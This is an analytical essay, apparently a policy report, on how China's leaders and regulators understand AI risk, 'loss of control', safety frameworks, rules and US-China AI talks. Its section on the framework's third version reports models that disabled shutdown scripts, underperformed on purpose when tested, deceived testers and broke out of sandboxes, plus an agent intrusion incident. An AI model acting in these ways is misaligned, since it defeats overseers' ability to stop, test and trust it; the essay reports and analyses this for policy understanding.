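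In RAND's *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, Jake Rinaldi and Shanshan Mei study what the security services want from "intelligentization", the party's term for building AI into police and other internal security work. They read professional journals from the police, the paramilitary police and Chen's ministry, along with planning documents and texts from the academies that train security forces. These sources describe platforms for detecting corruption, watching particular people and networks, and spotting possible unrest early. The Ministry of Public Security has built the most extensive systems, including profiles of the whole population.

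Xi has centralised authority over internal security, but the agencies that carry out the work remain fragmented. Rinaldi and Mei regard AI as a workaround that lets the central leadership see more and intervene earlier without reorganising those agencies. The party therefore treats AI as a means of protecting itself as well as a threat.

According to RAND, the new systems have their own weaknesses. A central platform can fail all at once, software meant to predict trouble raises more false alarms, and local officials still have reasons to falsify data. In such a system, an AI failure would also be a failure of regime security. However, the study shows how security professionals think about AI, and its sources don't record what the Politburo fears. It also doesn't rule out the first view, since officials can rely on a technology and still worry about losing control of it.

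### What "loss of control" refers to

Much of the disagreement is about the meaning of one word in Xi's Shanghai speech, 失控 (*shikong*, "out of control"). Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of it for AI in Chinese writing. Authors usually treat it as the opposite of control, and the glossary distinguishes two senses. In the first, a thing may stop working according to its rules or its users' wishes, as when a factory robot swings its arm at random. In the second, people may lose the ability to steer and manage it, as when an AI system performs its task well but nobody can switch it off.

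Some people use "loss of control" even more loosely. Global Times, a party newspaper, argued in September 2026 that excluding China from AI innovation would increase the risk of "loss of control in global AI development", which seems to mean a failure of cooperation between countries. Zhang Bo complained in 2022 that people had "already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". He meant the difficulty of controlling neural networks, the technology behind modern AI, rather than a rebellion by clever machines.

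Xi did not specify who or what would lose control. He mentioned losing control in a sentence about the speed of AI, so he could have meant AI developing faster than governments can manage.

His wording elsewhere makes a narrower meaning more likely. In Shanghai and in his January speech on future industries, he mentioned misuse separately from loss of control. So by loss of control he presumably means something else, most likely AI systems acting outside human command.

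In the DigiChina forum, Rebecca Arcesati also thinks Xi probably meant AI systems misbehaving. But she finds it unclear whether the leaders worry about alignment as foreign safety researchers understand it. "Control" in Chinese AI policy can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

Arcesati points to an essay published in the party's leading theoretical journal the day before the speech. The essay seems to use a wider idea of human control that includes preserving people's judgment and power. Li Qiang expressed the same worry at Wuzhen when he warned that people might become "appendages of technology".

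The speech therefore partly supports the first view. Xi probably had disobedient or unmanageable AI systems in mind, among other things, but nothing in the speech shows that he expects them to cause a catastrophe.

### Three versions of the Framework

The clearest official account of loss of control is in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which the national standards committee for cybersecurity (TC260) has published each September since 2024. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the committee drafted the third version under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, with help from official research centres, scientific institutes and companies. The framework is a good guide to what China's technical regulators think, but it has much less authority than a speech by Xi.

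The committee released the first version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), to put the Global AI Governance Initiative into practice. The Straits Times reports that it already included a scenario in which AI escapes. The drafters could not rule out that a future system might obtain resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes Version 1.0 as closer to a declaration of goals and principles.

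Version 2.0, from September 2025, added to the scenario a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in AI's intelligence before it seeks power. It also added a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the regulator's website said the principle was meant to guard against risks to human survival, including AI "breaking loose". China Daily's account, however, mentions the scenario after falling demand for labour and AI's consumption of electricity, land and water.

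Version 2.0 also introduced principles for grading risks by severity, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Sheehan and Singer found more concern in it about the abuse of open-source models, which anyone can download and alter. They say technical experts and policy advisers wrote the document, and those writers may be more alarmed about AI than the leaders are.

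TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says in its preface that AI has already shown a self-accelerating trend (自加速态势), in which models learn and optimise on their own and improve themselves recursively. If an AI system helps to design a better one, which then helps to design the next, progress could speed up without much human work. The framework says that people should watch closely whether the speed and direction of the technology will exceed human foresight and control.

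China's leaders do not say which danger they mean. They also write about the development of AI as a whole, which could outpace human understanding even if every individual system obeyed its operator.

The passage on inherent risks deals with individual systems and is much more concrete. It says that a model pursuing a task may obtain system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive its testers, hide its real abilities or refuse users' instructions. A box gives examples from industry reports. Some models, when told to shut down, changed or disabled the shutdown script and kept working. Others performed worse on purpose once they recognised they were being tested. Others broke out of an isolated environment and into real systems to improve their scores.

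The last example resembles the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, though the drafters name no company. They conclude that such behaviour makes it harder to operate a system safely, interrupt it and trust the results of safety tests. This is close to what foreign researchers mean by loss of control.

The third version also gives AI agents and robots their own sections. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, explains why in an interview with the state broadcaster, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). He says that since late 2025 AI has moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks, so what an agent does online can now affect the physical world.

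The preface refers to Xi's four questions from Shanghai and repeats the heading of his passage on risk, so the drafters wanted to appear to be following him. But version 2.0 had made preventing loss of control a principle several months before Xi is known to have spoken of technology getting out of control. Xi may have got the idea from the regulators, or they may all have got it from the same experts. Either explanation would support Carnegie's account of specialists influencing the leadership, but wouldn't show how worried Xi is.

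### Which risks come first

Drafters of official lists might put what they fear most at the top. Chen began with political security. The first risk in the Framework is that models make things up, and its summary of three classes of risk ends with the danger that AI might escape human control.

But both lists follow a conventional order. Chen's uses the usual order of national security texts. The Framework goes from flaws in the technology to its use and then to its effects on society, so its drafters were not ranking hallucination above human survival by listing it earlier.

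In TC260's third version, inherent risks include models that refuse to shut down, "certain countries" that use export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software, and attackers who trick a model into producing illegal information. In China, "illegal information" can mean political content, so the main concerns of both views appear within a few pages of one another.

The party's broader lists put AI among hazards that governments already manage, such as unsafe food and natural disasters. In 2023 Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and other Chinese experts signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The Third Plenum came closest to that comparison when it listed AI near biological risks, but its decision did not suggest that AI could end human life.

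### What would tell the two views apart

The two fears are compatible, because a party that wants to control everything important in China has good reason to fear an AI system that nobody controls. Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke, whose article The Korea Times published, sees Xi's interest in maintaining order as an opening for cooperation on AI risks. If an AI system shut down a city's electricity, the leaders would face a similar emergency whether a foreign spy had directed it or an agent had done it while carrying out another task. The Framework's section on cybersecurity covers both attackers who use AI and agents that form the intention to attack by themselves.

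Brian Tse, who heads the consultancy Concordia AI, told Reuters that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but differ in how they frame and rank them. CNA reports that Chinese policymakers generally see AI as a powerful technology that they can govern with standards, regulation and state oversight. That view would be compatible with a serious fear of losing control of AI, but not with a belief that extinction is likely whatever governments do.

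The views lead to different predictions when the two fears call for different policies. The most useful evidence would be a binding test for loss of control. The Framework's examples suggest that testers could order a model to stop and see whether it obeys, compare how it behaves when it does and doesn't appear to know that it is being tested, and give it a chance to leave an isolated environment. For the test to be binding, someone would have to set a failing mark and have the power to block the release of a model that fails. A government concerned only with political content would have little reason to impose such a test, because a model could pass every check on what it says about the party and still refuse to shut down.

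Wen calls the Framework guidance without legal force, though he expects regulators to use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical centre of the Cyberspace Administration, acknowledged in CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that regular professional testing still has gaps. He named contaminated training data, back doors in open-source components and the strength of models' safety guardrails. Guardrails matter for control, but Wang did not mention tests of whether a model deceives its testers or resists being switched off.

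Officials have gone further with agents. In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry listed "operational loss of control" among the security risks of agents. They told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and reversing improper behaviour, and said users should keep the final decision. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* reports that officials have begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which Tse says would be the first in the world. It also quotes Wang Lihong of the Cyberspace Administration, who asked for particular vigilance towards advanced models that escape sandboxes and attack real systems. A final standard that requires companies to test for such behaviour would support the first view more strongly than any speech so far, while one that deals mainly with data leaks and forbidden content would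 favour the second.

The choice of systems to test would also matter. Regulators who want to control what the public reads can concentrate on products offered to the public. Officials worried about a model escaping would need to test it before any release, because the Framework's examples show that a model can escape while still in a laboratory. They would also need to test the police platforms that RAND describes, where political loyalty and technical safety could conflict.

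What China tells other governments could also show which danger its leaders mean. Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Thorbecke doubts that it will do much, since Beijing declined an American call on a crisis line during the 2023 dispute over a Chinese balloon. If Chinese officials used the channel to report that a Chinese model had escaped its testers' control, they would accept embarrassment at home and abroad to contain a shared danger. A leadership concerned mainly with political security would find that very hard to do.

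## Whether growth or caution comes first

On 16 October 2026 Premier Li Qiang chaired a State Council meeting on AI Plus, the programme to spread AI through the economy. The same day, the Ministry of Commerce proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies that it said attackers could use against China. Xi, meanwhile, visited a data-centre hub in Inner Mongolia and told officials there to finish the remaining projects on schedule.

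Some observers think China puts growth first and treats its leaders' warnings about AI as secondary, because a government can fear AI and still decide that it must not slow down. Others disagree, pointing to rules that Chinese companies already have to obey. More sceptical observers think the warnings are mainly a tool of diplomacy.

### The case that growth leads

The State Council launched AI Plus in August 2025 with targets for smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to reach an adoption rate of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The plan's safety passage mentions opaque models, hallucination and discrimination, and repeats Xi's request for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. But the plan sets no targets for these, and officials who have to show results can count installed systems more easily than prevented accidents.

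The October 2026 meeting had similar priorities. According to the Singapore newspaper Zaobao, which draws on Xinhua's report, the meeting described AI as a "key variable" for future development. It called for practical applications to drive innovation, technical breakthroughs, more high-quality data, and better coordination between computing centres and the electricity supply. It addressed risk last, saying officials should coordinate development and security, tailor regulation to the industry and level of risk, strengthen risk assessment, and hold the "bottom line" of AI safety.

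A bottom line is a minimum that officials must not breach, so they can pursue growth freely as long as they stay above it. The summary doesn't say where the line is. Zaobao nonetheless took its headline from the sentence on risk, so a reader who saw only the headline would think the State Council had met to discuss safety.

Several specialists saw the same emphasis on growth in the April 2025 study session. In a DigiChina forum a week later, Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, concluded that China expects to win its competition with the United States through the adoption of AI, not a race to AGI. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute thought the leaders probably saw falling behind in AI as an existential threat. Helen Toner of CSET was struck by how little the message had changed since 2018, even though the technology had changed enormously. The readout did not mention generative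 AI, large language models or AGI.

Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment gave more weight to the warning, calling it Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns so far, and expected regulatory action soon. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI noted that texts at this level usually have a sentence or two on safety, while this one had a whole paragraph. But they thought the speech reinforced China's existing policy without changing its direction, and doubted it would speed up the work much because the agencies that write standards already had detailed plans. The contributors who took the warning most seriously didn't claim that it outranked growth.

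The growth-first view also has a theory behind it. Di Dongsheng is a professor at Renmin University who often talks with officials at the economic planning agency. In *China's AI Strategy*, he contrasts American companies, which he thinks are waiting for AI to become godlike, with Chinese ones that build it into mines, ports and hospitals. He compares Chinese AI to an experienced craftsman who keeps refining his skills. If AI remains a collection of specialised tools, the leaders have little reason to slow it down for fear of superintelligence. Di worries about unemployment and inequality, but his remedy is more adaptable institutions.

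Di wrote in September 2025, and he does not speak for the leadership. A year later, the drafters of the official AI safety framework described AI that speeds up its own development, which is hard to reconcile with his image of the craftsman. Rebecca Arcesati, in her introduction to the English translation of his essay, agrees that the leaders have so far favoured practical adoption. But she also calls Xi's belief that AI can fix the country's problems "no less messianic" than the American pursuit of superintelligence.

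### Beijing's answer to calls for a slowdown

In September 2026 American executives were calling for AI to develop more slowly, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that progress "should be slower". When reporters asked Guo Jiakun, the Chinese Foreign Ministry's spokesman, whether China's AI industry threatened the United States, he criticised fearmongering rather than joining the calls for a slowdown. He said that "threat narratives" and "malicious competition" made it harder to cooperate on regulation, according to Mint.

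This is weaker evidence that growth comes first than it looks, because the American proposals were not neutral. Dario Amodei of Anthropic also wanted democracies to keep their lead over China. Mint reports that he backed restrictions on advanced chips and called for measures that would slow China enough to widen the American lead. Global Times called his plan to contain China's AI an "unrealistic delusion". Even a government deeply worried about AI could have rejected such a plan, because China would have had to accept a permanent disadvantage.

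Rediff reports that Guo also said on 15 September that China puts equal emphasis on AI development and security, and that no single country or company could find effective solutions on its own. He wanted safeguards to keep pace with AI but did not suggest that AI development should wait for them.

On his visit to the White House, Xi spoke of a responsibility to manage AI and keep it under human control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Before the visit, President Trump had posted that he wanted to leave AI, which he prefers to call "super intelligence", "exactly where it is", and that this was "China's position also". Given Xi's remarks, the post is poor evidence that Beijing wanted AI left alone, though neither leader proposed a slowdown.

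### What Chinese rules already require

The best argument against the growth-first view is that China regulated generative AI early and has kept adding rules. A company can ignore a phrase in a speech more easily than a regulator who can keep its product off the market. But the rules address different dangers, and some require more of developers than others.

The Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023, forbid content that incites subversion or damages national unity. They also require providers to use lawful training data, prevent discrimination and protect personal information. A provider whose service could sway public opinion or mobilise people must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. Most of these duties concern political content and harm to users.

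The regulators softened the Measures before issuing them. The April 2023 draft required generated content to be true and accurate, which no chatbot can guarantee. The final version calls for providers to take effective steps to make content more accurate and reliable. It also exempts organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A laboratory could therefore train a model that resists shutdown, and use it internally, without breaking the Measures.

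The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, is the first version of that law to deal with AI. Its article on AI puts the party's formula into law, with development first. It says that the state supports basic research, key algorithms, training data and computing infrastructure, and that it will improve ethical norms and strengthen risk monitoring, assessment and supervision. The article covers a wide range of risks but gives AI developers no specific new duty.

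The rules on human-like AI services that took effect in July 2026 cover products such as companion chatbots, which imitate a personality and form an emotional bond with the user. In the draft it published in December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration told providers to watch for signs of dependence, remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and have a human take over if a user spoke of suicide. The draft also had special protections for children and the elderly, and the usual bans on political content. These measures may cost companies money, because chatbots that people can't stop using are profitable.

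Chinese regulators have been willing to restrict products to maintain political control and protect users. Their rules include much less about the dangers of advanced models before release. Officials have begun drafting a mandatory standard for AI agents, which could fill part of this gap.

China still has no general AI law. The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 listed a draft, but its plan for 2025 mentioned only work on legislation for the "healthy development" of AI. Chen Yixin and Fu Xiaoqiang were still asking for faster legislation in the autumn of 2026. The delay fits the growth-first view, since a broad law might burden an industry that the government wants to expand. Waiting could also be a reasonable way to regulate a technology that changes quickly, because ministries can revise their rules much faster than the legislature can amend a law.

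### Export controls on Chinese AI

The Commerce Ministry's October proposal comes closer to limiting advanced AI for security reasons. The ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to China's list of banned and restricted exports, Zaobao reports. Of these, 23 are in AI, and they cover large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The ministries invited comments until 15 November, but told companies to start registering exports of these technologies immediately.

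A ministry spokesman gave two reasons for the export proposal. First, the technologies could help someone attack critical infrastructure, the defence industry or core government systems, or get around national security defences. Second, they might endanger "the common security of humanity" if they reached malicious groups outside any government's control. The proposal therefore deals mainly with misuse. It would not cover a model that escaped from a laboratory in China, because the model would not be an export.

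The controls also would not stop a Chinese company from building a more capable model or selling it at home. The company could lose foreign customers, but the controls could also keep valuable knowledge from China's competitors, so it is hard to tell caution from protectionism. Arcesati had already found the same difficulty with the possible limits on open-source models. The ministry gave a security reason, but governments usually do when they restrict exports.

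The proposal also exempts technology already public through open-source release or academic papers. No export rule could recall it. But if companies can still publish new models, the exemption leaves a large gap, because a criminal can download an open model without buying anything from its maker. Closing the gap would hurt China's effort to spread its technology abroad. Di wants the government to use subsidies and diplomatic pressure to get other countries to adopt Chinese AI, "even at a loss if necessary", and he sees open-source models as one of China's main advantages.

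### The case that the warnings serve diplomacy

The leadership's longest public statements on AI risk, the 2023 Initiative and Xi's Shanghai speech, were for foreign audiences. Both combine a demand for human control with a complaint about American restrictions, such as Xi's objection to overstretching national security. This combination helps China by presenting Beijing as the responsible power in AI and Washington's chip controls as an obstacle to cooperation on a shared danger.

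Foreign Ministry spokespeople make the same argument in more routine settings. On 16 November 2026 a reporter asked Mao Ning about an agreement on AI supply chains between the United States and nine other countries. According to China News Service, she replied that AI is the common wealth of humanity and that governments should not draw ideological lines in it or form closed, exclusive circles. The October export proposal is hard to reconcile with her answer, since it would let Beijing decide which foreigners may have some AI technology.

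China can pursue this diplomacy through the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. The organisation's emphasis on cooperation and help for developing countries appeals to governments that fear being left out of AI, some of which may become customers for Chinese models. Guo said on 28 September 2026 that the UN should remain the main channel for AI governance, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik, and China has not asked other countries to treat the new organisation as a replacement for the UN.

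China is also making arrangements with individual governments. In November 2026 Li and Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, agreed to set up a dialogue on AI safety, governance and applications, UDN reports. The dialogue covers both safety and commercial use, so it could serve the Chinese leadership's diplomatic and economic aims.

Xi's private remarks are hard to explain as diplomacy. In January 2026 he told the Politburo to prepare for technology getting out of control, and Xinhua left the remark out of its summary. If he had meant the warning mainly for foreigners, Xinhua would have had good reason to publish it at once. He also called for monitoring and emergency response in speeches to Chinese officials more than a year before he recommended them to other countries. Diplomacy explains the timing and emphasis of the leaders' warnings about AI better than it explains why they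 give them.

### The dialogue with the United States

The dialogue with the United States is the most important test of whether this diplomacy produces practical results. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, held the first round in New York in September 2026. The meeting was part of the two countries' trade talks, the Commerce Ministry said in a report by CCTV News. The same negotiators were discussing tariff cuts and a new trade council, so either side could be tempted to use progress on AI as a bargaining chip.

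Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and create a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said another round would take place by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's Foreign Ministry called them the "China-US AI Dialogue" (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). The two governments otherwise described the agreement similarly, as an exchange of views on AI's risks and benefits.

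A foreign reporter suggested to Guo that the arrangement followed American thinking, since China had wanted broad international cooperation, including ethical rules, while the United States preferred a narrower focus on safety and warnings between particular parties. He asked whether China was changing its position. Guo repeated China's support for the UN and said China was also willing to use the dialogue with Washington. If the reporter was right, China had accepted something narrower than it usually asks for, which would be a small sign of real interest in safety.

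The channel will need a lot of work before it can carry a useful warning. Triolo, now at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two sides would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to share and assign technical staff to the job. Triolo thinks an agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

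The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. This would go further than a hotline, which helps only once something has gone wrong. Both countries might be reluctant, however, because the exchange would reveal something about their ability to test their own models.

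Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and Beijing had objected. Xi nonetheless asked for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

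Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would extend the understanding of November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But this is one participant's account, and it leaves "major" and "involved" undefined. An officer who approves a computer's list of targets without reading it might count as involved. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would check compliance.

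The two sides scheduled the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November and prepared it through the same trade channel, UDN reports. So far they have mostly agreed to talk, which requires little of either. The dialogue is consistent with real concern about AI, but also with wanting only calmer relations and lower tariffs.

### Warnings about waste

Some of the leadership's recent calls for restraint in AI are about poorly planned development rather than dangerous systems. On a visit to Ulanqab, the computing hub in Inner Mongolia, Xi warned against blind competition and development that ignored local conditions. The Korea Times' *Why Xi's warning against a 'blind' tech rush is suddenly ringing louder* connects his remarks with a *Study Times* commentary the following month, which argued that some local governments had rushed to secure land and buy chips without finding out what customers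 needed.

Some computing centres backed by local governments had bought cheaper chips that could not keep up with changing AI models, so the centres stood partly idle while advanced computing power remained scarce. Nationwide, 71.4% of data-centre rack space was in use at the end of June. A centre that can't attract customers still has to pay for electricity and maintenance, and local state-owned companies bear the loss. The *Study Times* commentary called this a financial risk and wanted markets to decide where the resources should go.

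Xi still supported computing centres. UDN's account of the visit, based on Xinhua's, does not include the warning. In that account, he called the national computing network an important project of the party leadership and asked officials to run the existing centres efficiently and turn computing power into economic growth. The two accounts are consistent if he wanted local governments to build centres that people would use. He also asked for "safe" (安全) operation, but listed it with efficiency and environmental standards, so he probably meant the safety of the facilities, not of the models that run on them.

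*Study Times* published its commentary a day after the authorities announced an investigation of Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary and a Politburo member known for supporting technology companies. Chip stocks fell sharply, although the announcement named no companies and gave no sign that the case concerned AI safety. If officials now approve fewer computing centres, AI development in China may slow, but the reason would be the market risk that Xi described in January, so the slowdown would not show that they had put caution before growth.

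### What accepting a real cost would look like

The clearest evidence that caution comes first would be an order to delay an important Chinese model because of what it could do. None of the official texts discussed so far describes such an order. It would be convincing only if it affected a leading company at a time when delay would help its competitors, and if the reason was an ability such as attacking networks rather than forbidden content.

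Outsiders might have trouble telling whether a model was delayed for safety reasons. A company can also postpone a model because it lacks chips or the model performs badly, and the authorities might prefer not to say that a Chinese system had failed a safety test. A published decision to delay a model would be much better evidence than a rumour about a missed launch date.

Smaller sacrifices would also help show whether growth or caution comes first. The government could require companies to report dangerous behaviour during internal tests, which Triolo thinks the incident channel would need. It could tell a company not to publish a powerful model openly, even though open release helps Chinese AI spread abroad. Or it could keep AI agents out of power grids and hospitals until they passed independent tests, and accept that AI Plus would miss its 2027 target as a result.

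## Whether the leadership underestimated the risks earlier

In October 2018 Xi asked the Politburo to guard against "potential risks" from AI. By July 2026 he was asking governments to improve their measures against loss of control. His stronger language could mean that China's leaders once took the dangers too lightly and have since corrected themselves. It could also mean that the technology has become more dangerous, in which case he may have been right both times.

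Whether China's leaders underestimated the risks earlier affects what to expect from them next. If warnings took years to reach them, the next one may take years too. But if they understood the dangers early and chose growth anyway, better information would do little to change their decisions.

### Who makes the claim

None of the specialists quoted so far says outright that China's leaders underestimated AI, but several come close. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group thinks model safety seemed a distant problem to decision-makers while Chinese models lagged. The news agency AFP reported in September 2026 that Chinese policymakers had "until now" concentrated on immediate risks, such as deepfakes and child safety, but that the hacking ability of the best models was leading Beijing to see the dangers differently (*AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks*, Gulf News).

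Sun Chenghao, who studies international security at Tsinghua University, told AFP that China and the United States were developing "a more realistic and shared understanding" of the risks. This implies that their earlier understanding was less realistic, but Sun didn't say whether either country had underestimated or overestimated the danger.

The most detailed account of the change is Matt Sheehan's August 2024 article, *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*. Sheehan writes that for most of the previous five years it was unclear whether Chinese scientists or policymakers shared Western worries about extreme risks, and that by 2024 evidence was mounting that they did. He is describing what outsiders could observe, and does not say that the leaders had been wrong before.

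### What the party admits

Chinese has standard phrases for admitting that a problem was underestimated, such as 估计不足 ("insufficiently estimated") and 认识不足 ("insufficiently recognised"). In the official texts discussed so far, neither phrase is used about the leadership's view of AI risk, and there is no equivalent admission in other words. An unpublished speech or an old article in a party journal might contain one, but officials don't present current policy as the correction of an error.

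Xi admits other failings. In the speech of 8 July 2026 that Hubei Daily printed, he lists too little original research in some fields, a poorly balanced workforce, low returns on spending, and blockages in how people think about and understand science work (思想认识). Later he says that too few discoveries reach industry, that some research money is wasted, and that the system for evaluating scientists still has many problems. On ethics and *anquan*, he calls AI a double-edged sword and asks for better risk assessment and monitoring, but admits no earlier failing.

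Xi had been similarly selective in April 2025 about which weaknesses he admitted. According to Xinhua's readout, he told the Politburo to "face disparities head-on", apparently referring to China's lag in AI. He may find it easier to admit weaknesses when doing so supports a call for greater effort. Admitting that the leadership had underestimated the risks would raise the question of who was responsible, and Xi himself had chaired the 2018 session. His silence is therefore weak evidence that he has no regrets about how the leadership judged the risks.

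Official commentary also describes steady progress. Two days after the Shanghai speech, the state news agency China News Service published a commentary that the army's website reposted. The agency wrote that China's laws, policies and ethical guidelines on AI have kept improving, and that the "fine horse" of AI runs both fast and steadily. Xi had said that AI should run this way, and the agency reports that it does.

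Party editors also do not give much emphasis to Xi's early warning in 2018. When Dangjian.cn collected his statements on AI in July 2026, its editors put two under the heading on risk awareness, from April 2025 and July 2026. They did not include the 2018 remark, which a People's Daily essay had used a month earlier to show his foresight. They may have preferred recent texts.

Weng Chunlu, a doctoral researcher at the Central Party School, comes closest to alleging neglect. In *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (2025), he argues that existing research treats AI as an ordinary problem of social governance and overlooks its future effects. He wants planners to imagine an AI equivalent of the Chernobyl nuclear accident and to prepare with safety thresholds, worst-case scenarios and back-up systems. He submitted the paper on 9 April 2025, about two weeks before the Politburo's second study session on AI.

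Weng is criticising other scholars, not the leadership. Academics routinely begin papers by saying that earlier research missed something, so his complaint is only weak evidence even about scholars. It does show that a researcher at the school that trains senior officials could publish such a complaint.

### Three different claims

"The leaders underestimated the risks" may mean that they did not see them. That would require that someone could see the dangers at the time, and that the warnings either did not reach the Politburo or did not affect its members' views. The best evidence would be a record of what the members heard and said, such as the text of Gao Wen's 2018 lecture or the briefing papers for the session. Public texts that never mentioned danger would be weaker evidence, because editors could have removed any mention of it.

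The leaders may instead have seen the risks but ranked them low. Evidence for this would come from budgets, staffing, deadlines, and decisions that put other goals ahead of safety. Calling this underestimation also assumes that the ranking was wrong given what people knew at the time. A minister who knows that a dam has a small chance of failing, but repairs a hospital first, has not necessarily underestimated the danger from the dam.

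The leaders may instead have expected one kind of harm and faced another, or expected it much later than it came. The best evidence of this would be an earlier forecast to compare with events. Failing that, it would help to find rules that officials wrote for one danger and then had to rewrite in a hurry for another.

Each claim also depends on the standard used to judge the leaders' views. Events since 2025 give a reasonable standard for cyberattacks, but there is none for human extinction because, as Sheehan notes, scientists still disagree about whether and when powerful AI could threaten humanity. One can show that a leader gave extinction less thought than some experts wanted, but not yet that he underestimated it.

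### How the wording changed

The table compares what Xi and the party's leading bodies said about the dangers of AI with what they wanted done.

| Date and occasion | How they described the danger | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|
| October 2018, Politburo study session | "potential risks" | Analyse and prevent them; keep AI safe, reliable and controllable |
| April 2023, Politburo meeting | "risk" | Attach importance to preventing it |
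| May 2023, National Security Commission | No danger from AI named | Improve the security governance of network data and AI |
| October 2023, Global AI Governance Initiative | "unpredictable risks and complicated challenges" | Keep AI under human control; test according to risk |
| July 2024, Third Plenum | No danger named | Set up a system to oversee AI safety |
| April 2025, Politburo study session | "unprecedented risks and challenges" | Laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response |
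| 8 July 2026, speech to scientists | A "double-edged sword" effect that is "increasingly apparent" | Ethical standards; better risk assessment, monitoring and emergency response |
| 17 July 2026, Shanghai speech | "inherent and secondary risks"; loss of control | The systems of April 2025; human control; prompt improvement of measures against loss of control |

The leaders' requests changed more consistently than their descriptions of the risks, from prevention in 2018 to preparation for emergencies in 2025. This is a change of substance as well as tone, because preparing for emergencies means accepting that prevention will sometimes fail. AI Safety in China found the April 2025 wording more specific than earlier texts and reported that it was the first time the government had called AI's risks unprecedented.

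The descriptions did not grow steadily stronger. The October 2023 Initiative, written for foreigners, describes more dangers than the plenum's decision nine months later, which was for party officials. Anyone who compared only those two texts would think the leadership had become less worried.

News reports sometimes made a statement sound more alarmed than it was. Taipei Times (2023) and Los Angeles Times' *China calls for stronger security measures to deal with risks from AI* (2023) both reported that the party had "warned" of risks from AI at the security commission's meeting of 30 May 2023. Both also mentioned that scientists and technology executives in the United States had issued a warning the same day, about what the Los Angeles Times report described as perils to humankind. Officials would have prepared the meeting well before then, but reporting the two together could make the commission's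 phrase about data and AI look like a reply to the American warning.

On 8 July 2026 Xi said that harmful effects were already showing, and on 17 July he spoke of losing control of AI. Neither point appears in the earlier rows. The first is relevant to whether the leaders misjudged how soon the dangers would arrive, and the second to whether they had overlooked the danger of losing control.

### Whether they failed to see the dangers

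Four years before ChatGPT appeared, Xi told the Politburo that AI carried "potential risks", so the leaders did not think the technology harmless. But the phrase could cover lost jobs, leaked data, a machine beyond anyone's control or almost anything else that later went wrong, so it does not show what kind of trouble Xi expected.

The texts roughly show how long the more extreme worries took to pass from specialists to Xi's speeches. Sheehan dates the first public concern among leading Chinese scientists and scholars to around 2020. An expert committee called for human control of AI in September 2021, and Xi did so about two years later. According to The Straits Times, a Chinese AI safety framework first explicitly included a loss-of-control scenario in September 2024. Xi is first known to have spoken of technology getting out of control sixteen months after that framework, and of AI in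 particular getting out of control twenty-two months after it.

The delays may mean that the leaders were slow to notice the risks. They may also mean that the party takes a year or two to turn an expert's phrase into one the general secretary can use. The delays are also calculated only from what the party published. If editors cut a remark about loss of control from the 2018 readout, as they did from the January 2026 readout, the leaders saw the danger much earlier than the public record suggests.

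Kevin Xu, who runs an American technology hedge fund, told AFP that Chinese and American worries about AI safety are more alike than different, but that in China they "don't get litigated or go viral in public". His remark supports the view that the leaders' public silence is weak evidence that they underestimated the risks, though it can't show what they were saying to one another in private.

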